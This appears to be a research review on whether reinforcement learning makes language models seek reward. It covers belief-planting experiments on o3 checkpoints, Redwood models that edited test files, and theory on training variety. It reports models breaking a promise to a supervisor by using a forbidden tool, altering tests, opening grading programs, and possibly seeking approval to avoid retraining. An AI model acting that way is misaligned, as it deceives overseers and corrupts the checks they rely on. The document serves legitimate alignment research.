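They chose three features that don't affect code quality: the type of quotation marks, which of two ways the code builds a list, and which of two ways it handles errors. The authorities were the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The law served as a control because there is no particular reason to expect a model to follow it.

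### Checking the measure

To test whether the method could identify a known motive, the team trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap always favoured the authority the copy had been trained to please. For example, when the team set the grader against users, the grader-pleasing copy had a gap of 81 points on the list-building feature.

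The user-pleasing copy did less well on three other sets of tasks, where its average gap slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues believe the copy was at fault, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and their training moved it towards users, but not far enough. That is plausible, but it means the sign of a gap is less reliable than a change in its size.

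Two models from Redwood Research provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their work. For the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Redwood already had the impression that training had affected the gpt-oss-120b model more strongly. The invented documents did not mention editing test files, so the cheating models had become more sensitive to graders in general, rather than just learning that one trick.

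### Results from one training run

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a single run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to increase the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the released o3. The researchers made 36 further models from each version, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and both directions of belief. They tested these models on 14 sets of programming tasks.

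From the earliest version to the latest, the average gap grew in the grader's favour in the three pairs that included the grader, and changed little in the other three. This pattern is the best evidence in the study, because under many other explanations all six gaps would have changed. If later versions just absorbed documents better, for instance, the gaps between users and European law should have changed too. The growth was strong on short programming tasks and on a test about promises, but smaller and mixed on two other sets of tasks.

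Choosing quotation marks to suit a grader is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment to test honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then had the model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and gave it a task it could finish only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with the gap in log-odds calculated from those rates.

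| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. In one transcript, it recalled that the leaders objected to broken promises, but reasoned that graders usually check whether tests pass. It then promised not to use the tool and used it.

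The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it had learned from any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader would reward honesty changed its behaviour. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty and promises. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

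These results count against a strong reading of Turner's objection, on which beliefs about reward play no part in a trained network's choices. They are compatible with a weaker reading, on which reward shapes a network and can produce attention to the grader, among other things. They also do not confirm the whole of the 2022 argument, in which the agent with the camera replaces the grader's verdict with one of its own. A model that breaks a promise to please its grader is still doing what it thinks the grader wants. Some behaviour falls between these two cases. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions looked for or opened the grading program in up to a third of cases, and Redwood's models altered the tests themselves.

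The measure also cannot distinguish a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake from one that has another aim and seeks approval to avoid being retrained. The difference would matter if the grader lost its power over the model, because the second model would then have no reason to keep pleasing it.

### How far the result extends

Højmark and colleagues studied one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks. They assumed the documents changed only the intended beliefs, but did not compare the models' general behaviour before and after. They had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, and models sometimes failed to recall a belief during a task that they could state when asked. If a new model showed no gap under this method, it would be hard to tell whether the model was indifferent to its grader or had not absorbed the belief.

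*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. This was a training-course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always increases reward-seeking.

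Anthropic has found related signs in its own models by examining their internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor found traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and increasingly so as training went on. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which shows that the representation was helping it earn reward. Being aware of a grader is different from siding with it against the developers, which Anthropic's tests did not measure.

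### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

When an agent learns the wrong goal, the usual remedy is more varied training. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Training with the coin in different places would correct this, but it would not correct an agent that pursued reward itself, because that strategy works wherever the coin is.

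More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

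An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each round of training in an environment doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds there. A narrow habit that works in only one environment starts with 10,000 times the weight of reward-seeking, which works in all of them. After 20 rounds in that one environment, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit still has 10,000 times the weight. If the 20 rounds are instead split evenly among ten environments, each with its own narrow habit that starts at the same weight, each habit doubles only twice. Reward-seeking still doubles 20 times and ends up with about 26 times the weight of any one habit.

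*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a more careful toy model. In this model, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate, however rare it is at the start. If such reasoning starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the variety by a roughly fixed factor offsets the difference. The model's assumptions may not hold for real systems.

Doing what the developers intend also works in many environments, so variety should favour it too. But errors in the rewards give reward-seeking an advantage. If intent-following starts level with reward-seeking in the example, but one of the ten environments rewards only cheating, it doubles 18 times instead of 20 and finishes with a quarter of reward-seeking's weight. On this reasoning, developers who varied their training without making the rewards more accurate would help both strategies displace narrow habits, but would leave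 reward-seeking with its advantage over intent-following.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses another simplified model to illustrate how a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning affect what the training amplifies. In that simplified model, early advantages tend to grow. If real training works like this, developers could benefit a good deal from giving a model the right dispositions before reinforcement learning begins.

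### Training a model on reasons

Hutter guessed that much of AIXI's behavior would depend on its upbringing. Upbringing can change only AIXI's beliefs, because the formula fixes its goal. In a trained network, upbringing may change the goal as well, and developers have begun to test which kinds of training have lasting effects.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) compared several kinds of training in experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting under pressure. Training on stories about AI systems that behaved well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those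 in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

The last comparison is the most informative. A model trained on material close to the test can pass it without learning anything general, just as an agent can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. Training on advice and reasons resembled the test less but still improved the model's results on it, so the model must have learned something broader than a set of answers.

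Seven months later, Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, gave a less hopeful account of the company's experience. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that certain methods can work on certain models and tests but also found that some training failed to carry over. Lindsey was describing what often happens, which matters more for a friendliness objective than the best case does, because a powerful agent would meet many situations unlike any in its training.

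A good score on a test of ethics is also ambiguous in the way that Højmark and colleagues describe. The model may have come to care about the reasons in its training, or it may have become better at recognising what graders of such tests reward. Researchers could use contrastive beliefs to tell these apart. They could train one copy of the improved model to believe that its grader now rewards misconduct and another to believe the opposite, then check whether both still behave well.
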